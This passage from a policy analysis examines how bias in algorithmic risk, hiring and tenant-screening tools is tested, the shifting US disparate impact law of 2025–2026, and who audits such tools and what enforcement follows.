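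In one simulation, the choices of a model that did not use race could have cut the jail population by 42 percent without increasing crime, while also reducing the share of prisoners who were Black or Hispanic. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, judges released about half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 percent. People in that group failed to appear in court 3.6 times as often as the average defendant.

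This is strong evidence against the claim that biased records make every algorithm worse than a judge. The study also benefited from relying heavily on failure to appear in court, which a court can record for every released defendant regardless of where police patrol. A tool that predicts drug arrests doesn't have that advantage.

The main weakness is that the gains come from a simulation in which judges follow the model. Zilka and colleagues cite a study of Virginia that found adopting a risk tool changed neither incarceration nor crime rates, and found no evidence that it changed racial disparities in sentencing. It isn't known how much attention the judges paid to the scores.

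Comparing the accuracy of people and algorithms provides weaker evidence. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that people and algorithms predicted reoffending about equally well under the conditions of an earlier experiment, but that algorithms did better on three other datasets. But if the recorded outcomes are biased, the more accurate predictor may just be better at predicting the bias.

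Liu lists research outside criminal justice with mixed results. One study found that algorithmic lenders discriminated substantially less than face-to-face lenders. Another found that automated loan processing increased lending to Black-owned firms, with the largest increase where lenders had been most prejudiced. But a gender-neutral job advertisement reached fewer women because advertising to women costs more.

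Liu's most instructive example is Airbnb's pricing algorithm. It narrowed the revenue gap between the Black and white hosts who used it, so it would have looked successful in a study of users alone. But the gap among all hosts widened because fewer Black hosts adopted it.

So a tool trained on biased records may still be fairer than the person it replaces. This is consistent with the four-step argument, which concludes only that we can't establish whether a particular tool is fairer from a good result against those records, or from a study of a different tool in another setting. A bail model's success in a simulation is little evidence of whether SafeRent treats voucher holders better than a landlord would.

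### What a test could add

Before examining the tool, an auditor could ask who records the outcome it predicts and what could change that record besides the behaviour it is supposed to measure. For example, private fair housing groups and the Justice Department processed 24,001 discrimination complaints in 2024 and 20,805 in 2025, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). Meanwhile, federal attempts to withdraw funding forced some of the groups to close temporarily and most to cut services. The Alliance warns that fewer complaints don't mean less discrimination, and anyone who used complaints to measure discrimination would probably report an improvement that didn't happen.

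If no better record exists, the auditor can at least publish a calculation like the one Fogliato and colleagues made. A judge learns much more from reading that 20 undetected reoffenders could reverse the test's result than from the word "calibrated".

If a tool's decisions affect the data it will later be trained on, the tester should simulate several rounds of use. In a simple version, the tester gives two groups the same real rate of an outcome but unequal records of it, runs the tool, adds only the outcomes that its decisions would reveal, and retrains it. If the tool's estimates for the two groups don't move closer together, retraining can't correct its mistakes, however well it does in the first round.

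A comparison with the existing process has to begin before launch, while people are still making decisions the old way. An employer could run the software for a few months without showing recruiters its output, then compare the two sets of choices. The results should include each group's rates as well as the gap between them, because the gap can narrow when one group does worse and no group does better.

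Following up people who were turned away is the most direct answer to selective labels. The landlord in the example could accept 50 of the 800 rejected voucher holders at random. About 15 would default if the score's 30 percent estimate were right, but only two or three would at the true rate of 5 percent. Fifty tenancies would be enough to distinguish the two rates, and the public agency would be paying most of the rent. The same experiment is harder to justify with defendants who may be violent, so comparing lenient and strict judges is a better method there.

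People subject to the decisions may also object to things that no fairness measure covers. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 US residents about automated decisions on prison sentences, hiring, mortgages and medical insurance in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Participants preferred human decisions in three of the four cases, often because they wanted someone to consider circumstances missing from the data. They also saw unfair results as a failure of accuracy.

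The survey participants were paid volunteers judging imaginary systems, and the researchers didn't know which of them had faced such a decision themselves. Answering a survey also gives people no influence over a real tool. An appeal gives them some, and it can also produce evidence. If many applicants like Monica Douglas win their appeals and then pay their rent, the landlord learns something about the score that its tests couldn't show.

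Sometimes the results are a reason not to deploy the tool, or to use its predictions for something less harmful. *Case Study* (2020) describes a model that predicts repeat misdemeanours so that social services can offer help. Its designers don't assume that future contact with the justice system is an unbiased record of crime, and explore a fairness goal meant to counteract existing disparities between groups. Wrongly flagging someone still wastes a place on the programme, but that person gets an offer of help instead of a longer stay in jail.

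SafeRent's settlement is a partial and temporary decision not to deploy its scoring algorithm. Landlords now review voucher holders' credit and eviction records without a score. They may judge these applicants more or less generously than the algorithm did, and the agreement's terms on SafeRent's service don't require anyone to check which.

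## Whether a measured gap may lawfully be corrected

An employer that finds a racial gap in its hiring software may break the law by ignoring the gap or by correcting it the wrong way. US law forbids both unjustified disparate impact and decisions about people because of their race. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that federal regulators had applied the disparate impact rule in a way that pushes employers to make illegal decisions based on race.

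### The three steps of a claim

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power used a high-school education and a general intelligence test as job requirements. Both excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the claim into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Justice Department's opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps:

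1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap.

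Suppose a warehouse's software rejects anyone who has been out of work for six months, and so selects 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. Women who sue would start with those figures. The warehouse might reply that people who have been out of work for that long tend to quit early. The women could still win if software that did not count time spent caring for children predicted quitting just as well.

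EU law on indirect discrimination also requires no proof of intent. Once a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A practice is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the employer in effect has to address alternatives that a US applicant would have to find and prove.

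### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Machine learning makes alternatives much easier to find. *D-Hacking*, by Black, Gillis and Hall, describes research showing that a developer can train two models on almost the same records, changing only the random starting values or the order of the records, and get different predictions for many individuals. The two models may be about equally accurate but differ in the size of the gap between groups.

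Suppose an employer trains 200 models to predict which new workers will stay for a year. It tests them on 1,000 white and 1,000 Black former recruits, and each model selects the 850 people it rates most likely to stay. Three of the models give these results:

| | Correct predictions | White people selected | Black people selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,608 (80.4%) | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
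| Model B | 1,602 (80.1%) | 460 | 390 | 0.85 |
| Model C | 1,520 (76.0%) | 430 | 420 | 0.98 |

None of the models uses race, and the employer uses it only to compare their results. On accuracy alone, the employer would choose model A, but model B makes only six more mistakes in 2,000 predictions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Rejected Black applicants who discovered model B would have a good argument at the third step. Model C would help them much less, because it makes 88 more mistakes than model A and the employer could fairly say that it doesn't do the job as well.

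Some lenders already run searches like this. Without one, neither side in a lawsuit would know that model B was possible.

### Models that look fair by luck

The more models a developer tries, even in good faith, the more likely one of them will look fair by chance. Black and colleagues call this d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant.

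Suppose a company trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and tests each on a different random sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The measured gaps will typically differ from the true gap by about 2 points, and the lowest of the 20 will probably be around 6. If the company picks that model and tests it on new people, the measured gap will probably be about 10.

Black and colleagues used mortgage data from Boston to demonstrate the problem. They trained four types of model with software meant to equalise the results for men and women, on each of ten random divisions of the data into training and test records. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had an average gap of 20 points, about twice that of any other type. But on its best division the gap was only 6.7 points, while the other three types had gaps of 8.4 to 12.8 points on the same division.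 A lender that reported only this test could have presented the type with the largest average gap as the fairest.

The remedy is to choose the model with one set of records, then measure its gap on records not used in that choice and publish the second figure. Model B should be tested this way before it replaces model A. With another 1,000 people from each group, the margin of error on its gap would be about 4 points either way, but with 100 from each group it would be about 14, too wide to tell whether a 7-point gap was real.

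Testing a model on new records from the same place may still mislead. In another experiment, a model had a gap of 1.0 point in the county that includes Boston but 5.9 points in a more rural area nearby, where a different type of model did best.

Black and colleagues also want developers to commit to a testing method in advance and record every analysis they try. A regulator could go further by testing models on data that developers have never seen, and replacing that data regularly so that nobody can gradually fit a model to it. Courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a gap is not due to chance, and Black and colleagues would apply a similar standard to companies that claim to have closed a gap. That seems fair, since the company chooses which model to present and usually holds all the data.

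### The Justice Department's argument

The opinion of 9 June 2026 answered a question from the chair of the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment by the government, not equal results.
2. Nearly every job requirement or hiring process affects some group more than another.
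3. If unequal results alone can make employers liable, employers will watch their racial results and change their decisions to avoid lawsuits.
4. An employer that changes a neutral practice in order to alter the racial balance intentionally discriminates against whichever group loses by it.
5. The government may not push private employers into discrimination that it could not lawfully practise itself.
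6. Liability for effects alone is therefore unconstitutional, and so are the federal employee-selection guidelines of 1978, which contemplate it.

The office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The firefighters who would have been promoted sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that before taking such a step, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable, and that New Haven didn't have one.

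The opinion would keep disparate impact claims under Title VII as a way of detecting practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, but with three limits. First, an employer would need to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and courts would presume this of background checks, aptitude tests and diploma requirements. Second, the applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap. Third, any alternative would have to work just as well, taking cost into account, and the employer would win if that was "reasonably debatable".

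These limits would change the result for model A. Under the 1978 guidelines, the employer would have to prove that the model is valid for the job and document 19 to 34 "essential" items, by the office's count, depending on the type of study. Under the opinion, the employer could defend model A by pointing out that staying for a year is plausibly related to the job, and then reject model B by arguing that six extra mistakes might matter.

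The office expressly left age discrimination law out of its argument because courts treat race, but not age, as a suspect classification. The argument therefore doesn't cover the age claim against Workday.

### Arguments against the opinion

The text of the 1991 law is the most direct obstacle. Under it, an applicant who shows that a practice causes a disparate impact wins, without having to prove intent, unless the employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court had already ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that those findings were doubtful, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be true, but the Court said its rule covers even employers without discriminatory intent.

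Congress passed the 1991 amendment partly to reverse *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), which had made disparate impact cases harder to win by leaving the applicant with the burden of persuasion on business justification. For the third step, the amendment requires courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that ruling. The office nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* for its requirement that an alternative be equally effective, including in cost. This is partly defensible because *Wards Cove* took the wording from a 1988 opinion, though only four justices had joined that part. The office makes a stronger point when it notes that Congress never defined "business necessity", but "rational" is still a generous reading of "necessity".

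Both sides can cite *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions and might lead to quotas. It required a robust causal link between the practice and the gap, and said that defendants must have room to explain their policies. The office bases its three limits largely on these passages. But the Court still allowed the claims despite the danger of quotas, and it did not require plaintiffs to show that anyone probably meant to discriminate.

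The office takes that requirement from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case in which the Court held that a law against discriminatory results applies only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Employment law has a different text and history, so the holding doesn't automatically extend to it, but *Callais* makes it more likely that the current Court would agree with the office. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) expect the office's opinion to serve as groundwork for a challenge to *Griggs*.

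In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, responded to the administration's wider campaign with the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which calls disparate impact liability a "longstanding, constitutional tool". They argue that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed. Like the Office of Legal Counsel, they value disparate impact claims as a way to expose hidden intent, but they also want to remove unintended barriers that serve no good purpose. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but it indicates that these states will keep enforcing the law.

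### Is choosing a model a racial decision?

The fourth premise matters most for anyone who wants to correct a biased model. If the employer chooses model B because it selects more Black people, then on the office's reasoning the employer discriminates against the 40 white people model A would have selected instead. The opinion's wording covers "facially race-neutral actions" whose purpose is to alter racial balance, though it doesn't discuss software.

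The usual reply is that choosing between models doesn't treat any individual by race. Model B applies the same rule to every applicant and doesn't receive anyone's race as an input. Nobody has a right to model A's result either, because random starting values partly determine who falls just above or below the line. In *Ricci*, by contrast, the firefighters had studied for a particular exam and taken it before the city discarded the results. The Supreme Court added in that case that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

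This reply is good but incomplete. Suppose an employer compared equally accurate models and deliberately chose the one that selected the fewest Black applicants. Most people would call that intentional discrimination, even though the model ignored race. A defender of model B also has to argue that removing an unnecessary disadvantage differs from creating one. The office rejects that distinction when the motive is racial balance, while the attorneys general rely on something like it.

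The office's position also creates a problem for an employer that has an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap. Under the office's third limit, refusing the alternative gives a court reason to suspect discrimination, but under its fourth premise, adopting it because of the smaller gap is discrimination. The employer could avoid this problem by finding some other reason to prefer model B, but the employer would then gain a legal advantage by not writing down its real reason.

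The 1991 law forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race or sex, or to use different cut-offs, which rules out a separate threshold for each group in hiring. Discarding a model after real applicants have received their scores resembles what New Haven did. Comparing models before they score any applicants, without race as an input, is the safest of these methods under existing case law, though how safe it will remain is uncertain.

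### Where the federal rules stand

An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have since changed their rules and enforcement, but Congress has not changed the statutes.

In employment, the EEOC had closed its pending disparate impact charges by 30 September 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC. Applicants can therefore still sue. The 1978 guidelines still seem to be in force, because there is no sign that the rescission Law360 reported has become final. The EEOC has moved faster on other matters. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring, according to HR Dive's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction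 and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). On 8 December it voted to end the annual workforce reports that supply the racial categories for New York's hiring audits, according to the Associated Press (2026).

The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed on 14 January to delete its rule on discriminatory effects and leave the matter to the courts. Comments closed on 13 February. HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the existing one still seems to be in force. In a letter summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), state attorneys general objected that HUD had given no reasoned explanation. Deleting the rule would remove HUD's account of who has to prove what, but tenants could still bring claims under *Inclusive Communities*.

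The CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, has issued a final rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, its regulation on equal access to credit, from 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The regulator now says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. A lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule. Two community organisations filed another in Massachusetts on 29 October, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped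 enforcing disparate impact claims.

The most important change for criminal justice is probably the Justice Department's final rule of 10 December 2025. It ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, the law against discrimination by recipients of federal money. National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) explains that the rule covers state and local agencies and took effect immediately. Private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI over unintended effects since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so a defendant who objected to a county's risk score on that ground depended on federal agencies to bring the complaint.

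The June opinion is also in tension with Congress's order to reduce disparities in PATTERN, the department's own prison risk score. The opinion concerns employment, but its premise about deliberately changing the racial balance would apply at least as strongly to the government.

### State laws pull in different directions

New York wrote disparate impact liability into its human rights law in December 2025, and New Jersey adopted detailed rules that month or soon after, effective January 2026, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block New Jersey's rules, arguing that lenders can comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument brings the Office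 of Legal Counsel's third premise before a court, which may have to decide whether choosing a model like B counts as race-conscious.

By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids using AI with intent to discriminate and specifies that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent, according to the National Law Review. The same software with the same gap could therefore expose an employer to liability under New York law but not under the Texas AI law.

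### To test or not to test

Employers now face some legal risk whatever they do. An employer that tests its software and finds an impact ratio of 0.7 has created a document that rejected applicants can use against it, especially if it then does nothing. If it switches models, white applicants might sue and cite the same document as proof of a racial motive. The EEOC's chair has encouraged white men to bring claims over diversity programmes.

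The absence of a bias test becomes evidence if an employer is sued. DCI Consulting describes a state rule that lets employers cite anti-bias testing in their defence, which an employer that never tested could not do. Applicants who sue can also usually obtain the employer's records and calculate the ratio themselves, so the employer may first learn of the gap from its opponents. Not testing may still look safer, and economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients have asked for broad audits in recent years. New York City's audit law, however, requires an audit from employers who use covered software.

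Federal policy may also change again before courts review the decisions employers make now. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that many of these decisions are unlikely to reach litigation before President Trump's term ends. A large employer therefore still seems better off testing. It can reduce the risk by comparing models before any applicant depends on the result, keeping race out of the inputs, and recording in advance how much accuracy the job requires. If model B meets that standard on fresh data, the employer can at least show that it chose a tool accurate enough for the job.

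## Who tests, who checks and what happens after a bad result

An employer that tests its own hiring software can keep a bad result to itself, and so can the vendor that sold it. Whether anyone else finds out, and whether anyone has to act, depends on who runs the test. There are four common arrangements:

| | Who chooses the data | Who pays | Who sees the result | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
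| The vendor tests itself | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, unless it publishes | Whatever the vendor decides |
| A paid auditor tests | Usually the client, within any legal rules | The employer or vendor | The client, and the public if a law requires a summary | Nothing automatic, unless a law or settlement sets a pass mark |
| A regulator inspects | The company at first, but the regulator can demand more | The company for its own tests, the public or industry fees for the inspectors | The company and the regulator | An order to correct the problem, then formal enforcement |
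| Outside researchers get the data | The researchers, from whatever records they can obtain | Usually universities or research funders | Anyone who reads the study | Nothing, unless a regulator, court or customer acts on it |

Researchers at the hiring software company pymetrics reported an average impact ratio that passed, and auditors paid by pymetrics confirmed that the company checked models before release. Only the outside study by Bommasani and colleagues revealed that some positions failed.

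### Independence and access

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor for hiring software. The city's rules under the law disqualify anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the software, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor picks the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor with a reputation for finding problems may get less work. The city could remove the incentive to overlook problems by collecting the fees itself and assigning auditors at random.

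Even an honest auditor can depend on the client for data. Guidehouse, which checked Meta's housing ads, worked from tables that Meta had prepared. An auditor who can sample the original records is in a much stronger position than one who receives a finished spreadsheet, whoever pays for the audit.

Outside researchers don't have to please a client, but they need a way to get data. Bommasani and colleagues had the company's consent, the reporters who investigated COMPAS used public records, and Imana and colleagues bought advertisements like any other customer. Researchers get the richest data when a company consents, but companies that expect embarrassing results are less likely to do so, so studies of willing companies probably make an industry look better than it is. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, which could help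 them study housing ads but not tenant scores.

### The record of Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing its hiring law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers, and the students found 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only some uses of software and each employer judges whether its own use is covered.

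New York City's AI hiring law applies when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count under the city's rules: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

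Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, a recruiter's rating 35 percent and a written test 25 percent. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, the score no longer outweighs every other factor, and the employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply even though the score's weight hasn't changed. The employer doesn't have to report its reasoning to anyone. An outsider who finds no audit on its website can't tell whether the employer is exempt, in breach or not using such software.

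Official weights may also understate the software's influence, since people with the final say tended to follow biased advice in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. An employer could mistakenly believe that its recruiters make the decisions.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 and published the results that December as audit report 2024-N-6. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

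The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, and the city hasn't confirmed them. But researchers at Cornell University or the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits. The sample therefore left out every employer that had published nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Its resources may be limited, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test calls never reached the department.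 Most rejected applicants also can't know that software scored them unless the employer gave the notice the law requires.

The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, create a process for finding violations nobody has complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. These changes should improve how the city handles complaints, but it will still mostly depend on complaints to find violations.

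The size of the penalty matters less than the chance of paying it. The maximum is $1,500 per violation per day, so a year-long violation could cost up to $547,500. If an audit costs $40,000, an employer that cares only about money would skip it unless the chance of paying that maximum were above about 7 percent. Two years of enforcement turned up one problem, so few employers would have put the chance that high.

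That may be changing under Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The same piece advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy, announced in autumn 2026, emphasises enforcing existing laws. His early priorities also include pricing and subscription cancellation, so hiring audits are not the only demand on the new staff. In *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

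The city's supervision of its own agencies is also partly voluntary. A state audit in August 2026 found that agencies reported their own AI tools and that some risk assessments were optional, according to City & State (2026).

### What inspection does for lenders

American lenders have had to test for discrimination for much longer than New York employers, and regulators supervise them differently. Examiners from agencies such as the CFPB can inspect a lender routinely, even if no one suspects it of discrimination. They can direct the lender to correct a weakness, and they can begin formal enforcement if it doesn't. The EEOC, by contrast, almost always waits for a worker or applicant to complain.

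Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by the law described a team dedicated to fair lending. In the usual procedure, staff first rate how much harm a model could do. They then check its inputs, often sorting them into green, yellow and red lists, and keep the red ones out. They test high-risk models, such as those that approve loans or set interest rates, for disparate impact. If they find a gap, they look for a less discriminatory alternative.

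The interviewees said that inspections drove this work much more than lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said "we go through fair lending exams all the time" and that the search for alternatives was mainly meant to avoid an unpleasant exam. Another interviewee, who had seen no regular bias testing in insurance, doubted that insurers would do it unless someone required them to.

These are opinions about motives, and compliance staff may overstate the role of regulators because doing so strengthens their position inside the company. The sample also included no one from smaller lenders or state regulators. Still, regulation probably explains much of why nearly all these lenders had formal procedures, which many companies not covered by the law lack. The study doesn't show how much the procedures reduced discrimination, because the researchers collected interviews, not lending results.

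Lenders that said they had searched for a fairer model could mean entirely different things. A few trained thousands of models and chose the fairest among those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best. Most removed one input at a time and retrained the model. This often fails with complex models because several inputs may carry the same information. If a model uses both a person's postcode and the distance to their nearest bank branch, removing either one may change very little. One lender often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, saying it wouldn't know what to change.

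Another lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treated the model as low risk if it didn't make the disparity worse. A model that reproduced the effects of earlier discrimination would pass this check. The check also does little to show whether another model could predict as well with a smaller disparity.

Lenders also disagreed about how much accuracy to give up. Some rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One interviewee objected that the same companies let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5 percent before retraining it, and asked why they accepted that loss for safety purposes but not to reduce a racial gap. It's a good question, although a lender might answer that it tolerates gradual decline because retraining is expensive, while choosing a worse model at the start is an avoidable loss.

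A bad test result went to the fair lending team, but executives made the final decision. They could reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. At many lenders, model developers were not allowed to see bias test results because lawyers feared the developers would start using race in their designs. Some developers were told only to change the model, without being given the analysis that would have shown them how. One lender gave its developers an automatic bias check that revealed no individual's race. It limited how often they could run the check because someone who ran it 150 times might indirectly work out what the lender was trying to hide.

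Black and colleagues found that regulators also influenced what lenders left out. Lenders mostly tested for bias by race and sex, although the law also covers age and other traits, partly because examiners seemed satisfied with that. When the CFPB signaled it would accept race estimated from surnames and addresses, that method became common. But regulators never specified how large a gap was too large or how much accuracy a lender should give up to close it, and several interviewees wanted a number. More detailed rules would have made the tests easier to compare, but might have prevented the more ambitious lenders from trying better methods.

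Inspection has two further weaknesses. The results are confidential, which encourages lenders to be candid with examiners but prevents borrowers and researchers from checking them. Inspection also depends on the regulator's willingness to do it. Even before the federal retreat from disparate impact extended to the CFPB's lending rules, the agency had said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. That ended most of its scrutiny, although the statute had not changed.

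### What a lawsuit can reveal

Applicants who can't rely on an inspector can sue, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would never publish. *Mobley v. Workday* is the largest current example in hiring. In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the claims, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had argued that California's civil rights law didn't apply. The judge called that argument "odd" for a company based in California and warned that it could expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

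On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says would include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, about four years after the case began. The court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminates.

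The filings contain information that applicants could not have discovered on their own. Besides Candidate Skills Match, the case concerns Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the three features using different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Of the roughly 600 employers mentioned in the applicants' statements, 112 had enabled at least one.

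But a court can only order a company to produce records that exist. Workday says the data it handed over contains no ages, so the applicants' expert did not analyse age. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for the age discrimination claim, which 15,000 people have joined. An expert might estimate age from graduation dates, much as Meta estimates race from surnames, but Workday would dispute the estimates. The applicants' expert also declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

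Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that used the features and employers that didn't. Those reports could match even if the features hurt older applicants. If employers interviewed 4 percent of older applicants without the software and 2 percent with it, the software would have halved their chances, but almost everyone in both groups would still report rejection or silence. It would be better to compare interview rates for older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on.

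The vendor's strongest argument may be that employers made the decisions, so a court would have to examine each job separately. If the judge agrees, applicants would have to prove hundreds of smaller cases, and each employer would hold only its own part of the evidence, making systemic rejection very hard to show. If the judge disagrees, the vendor may face a single case covering all the employers. It could fairly object that they configured its software in different ways and shouldn't be treated alike.

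Lawsuits are also slow, and most of these applicants will have found other work or stopped looking by the time a court rules. The main advantage of a lawsuit over an audit is that a court can order compensation and changes. A settlement can also require testing, as SafeRent's did.

### Which duties are in force

Few laws require anyone to test for bias. The table shows the status of the main ones as of December 2026 and which of the three domains they cover.

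| Law | What it requires | Status | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US First Step Act | Annual validation of the prison risk score, with comparisons by group | In force, but the latest listed review is from August 2024 | Criminal justice |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Annual independent audit, public summary and notice | In force | Employment |
| Illinois HB 3773 | No discriminatory effect, and notice that the employer uses AI | In force since January 2026, detailed rules postponed | Employment |
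| California employment regulations | No mandatory audit, but testing counts as evidence | In force since October 2025 | Employment |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Notice, with testing as possible evidence | Hiring duties due in October 2027 | Employment |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Annual impact assessments | Dropped before they took effect | Would have included employment and housing |
| EU AI Act | Checks for bias in the data used to build high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 | Employment and some criminal justice tools |

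*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Illinois also forbids employers to use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected trait. Employers there don't have to test their software, but without a test they would struggle to know whether it has the discriminatory effect that the law prohibits. Connecticut's legislators modelled their law on New York's but left out the audit, and also dropped an earlier proposal that employers explain the main reasons for an adverse decision. Applicants there will learn that software was involved and what data it used, but not whether it treats groups differently.

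In California and Connecticut, employers have an incentive to test for bias because courts can consider that testing when they judge discrimination claims. California's regulations mention the quality of the tests, how recent they are and how the employer responded to the results, so an employer that finds a gap and does nothing gets little credit for testing.

The EU's AI Act will reach further, but a company that provides a hiring tool, or a tool that estimates someone's risk of reoffending, can normally carry out the required assessment itself. Authorities can later demand its documents and data. The Act doesn't list tenant screening as a separate category, although it could still cover a score that evaluates a person's creditworthiness.

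Housing has the least protection of the three domains. No law in the table that is now in force requires anyone to test a tenant score. Renters depend on general fair housing law and on agreements such as SafeRent's, which each bind one company for a few years. American defendants and prisoners have only slightly more protection, because the First Step Act covers a single federal tool and most criminal cases are in state courts.

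### The case against mandatory testing

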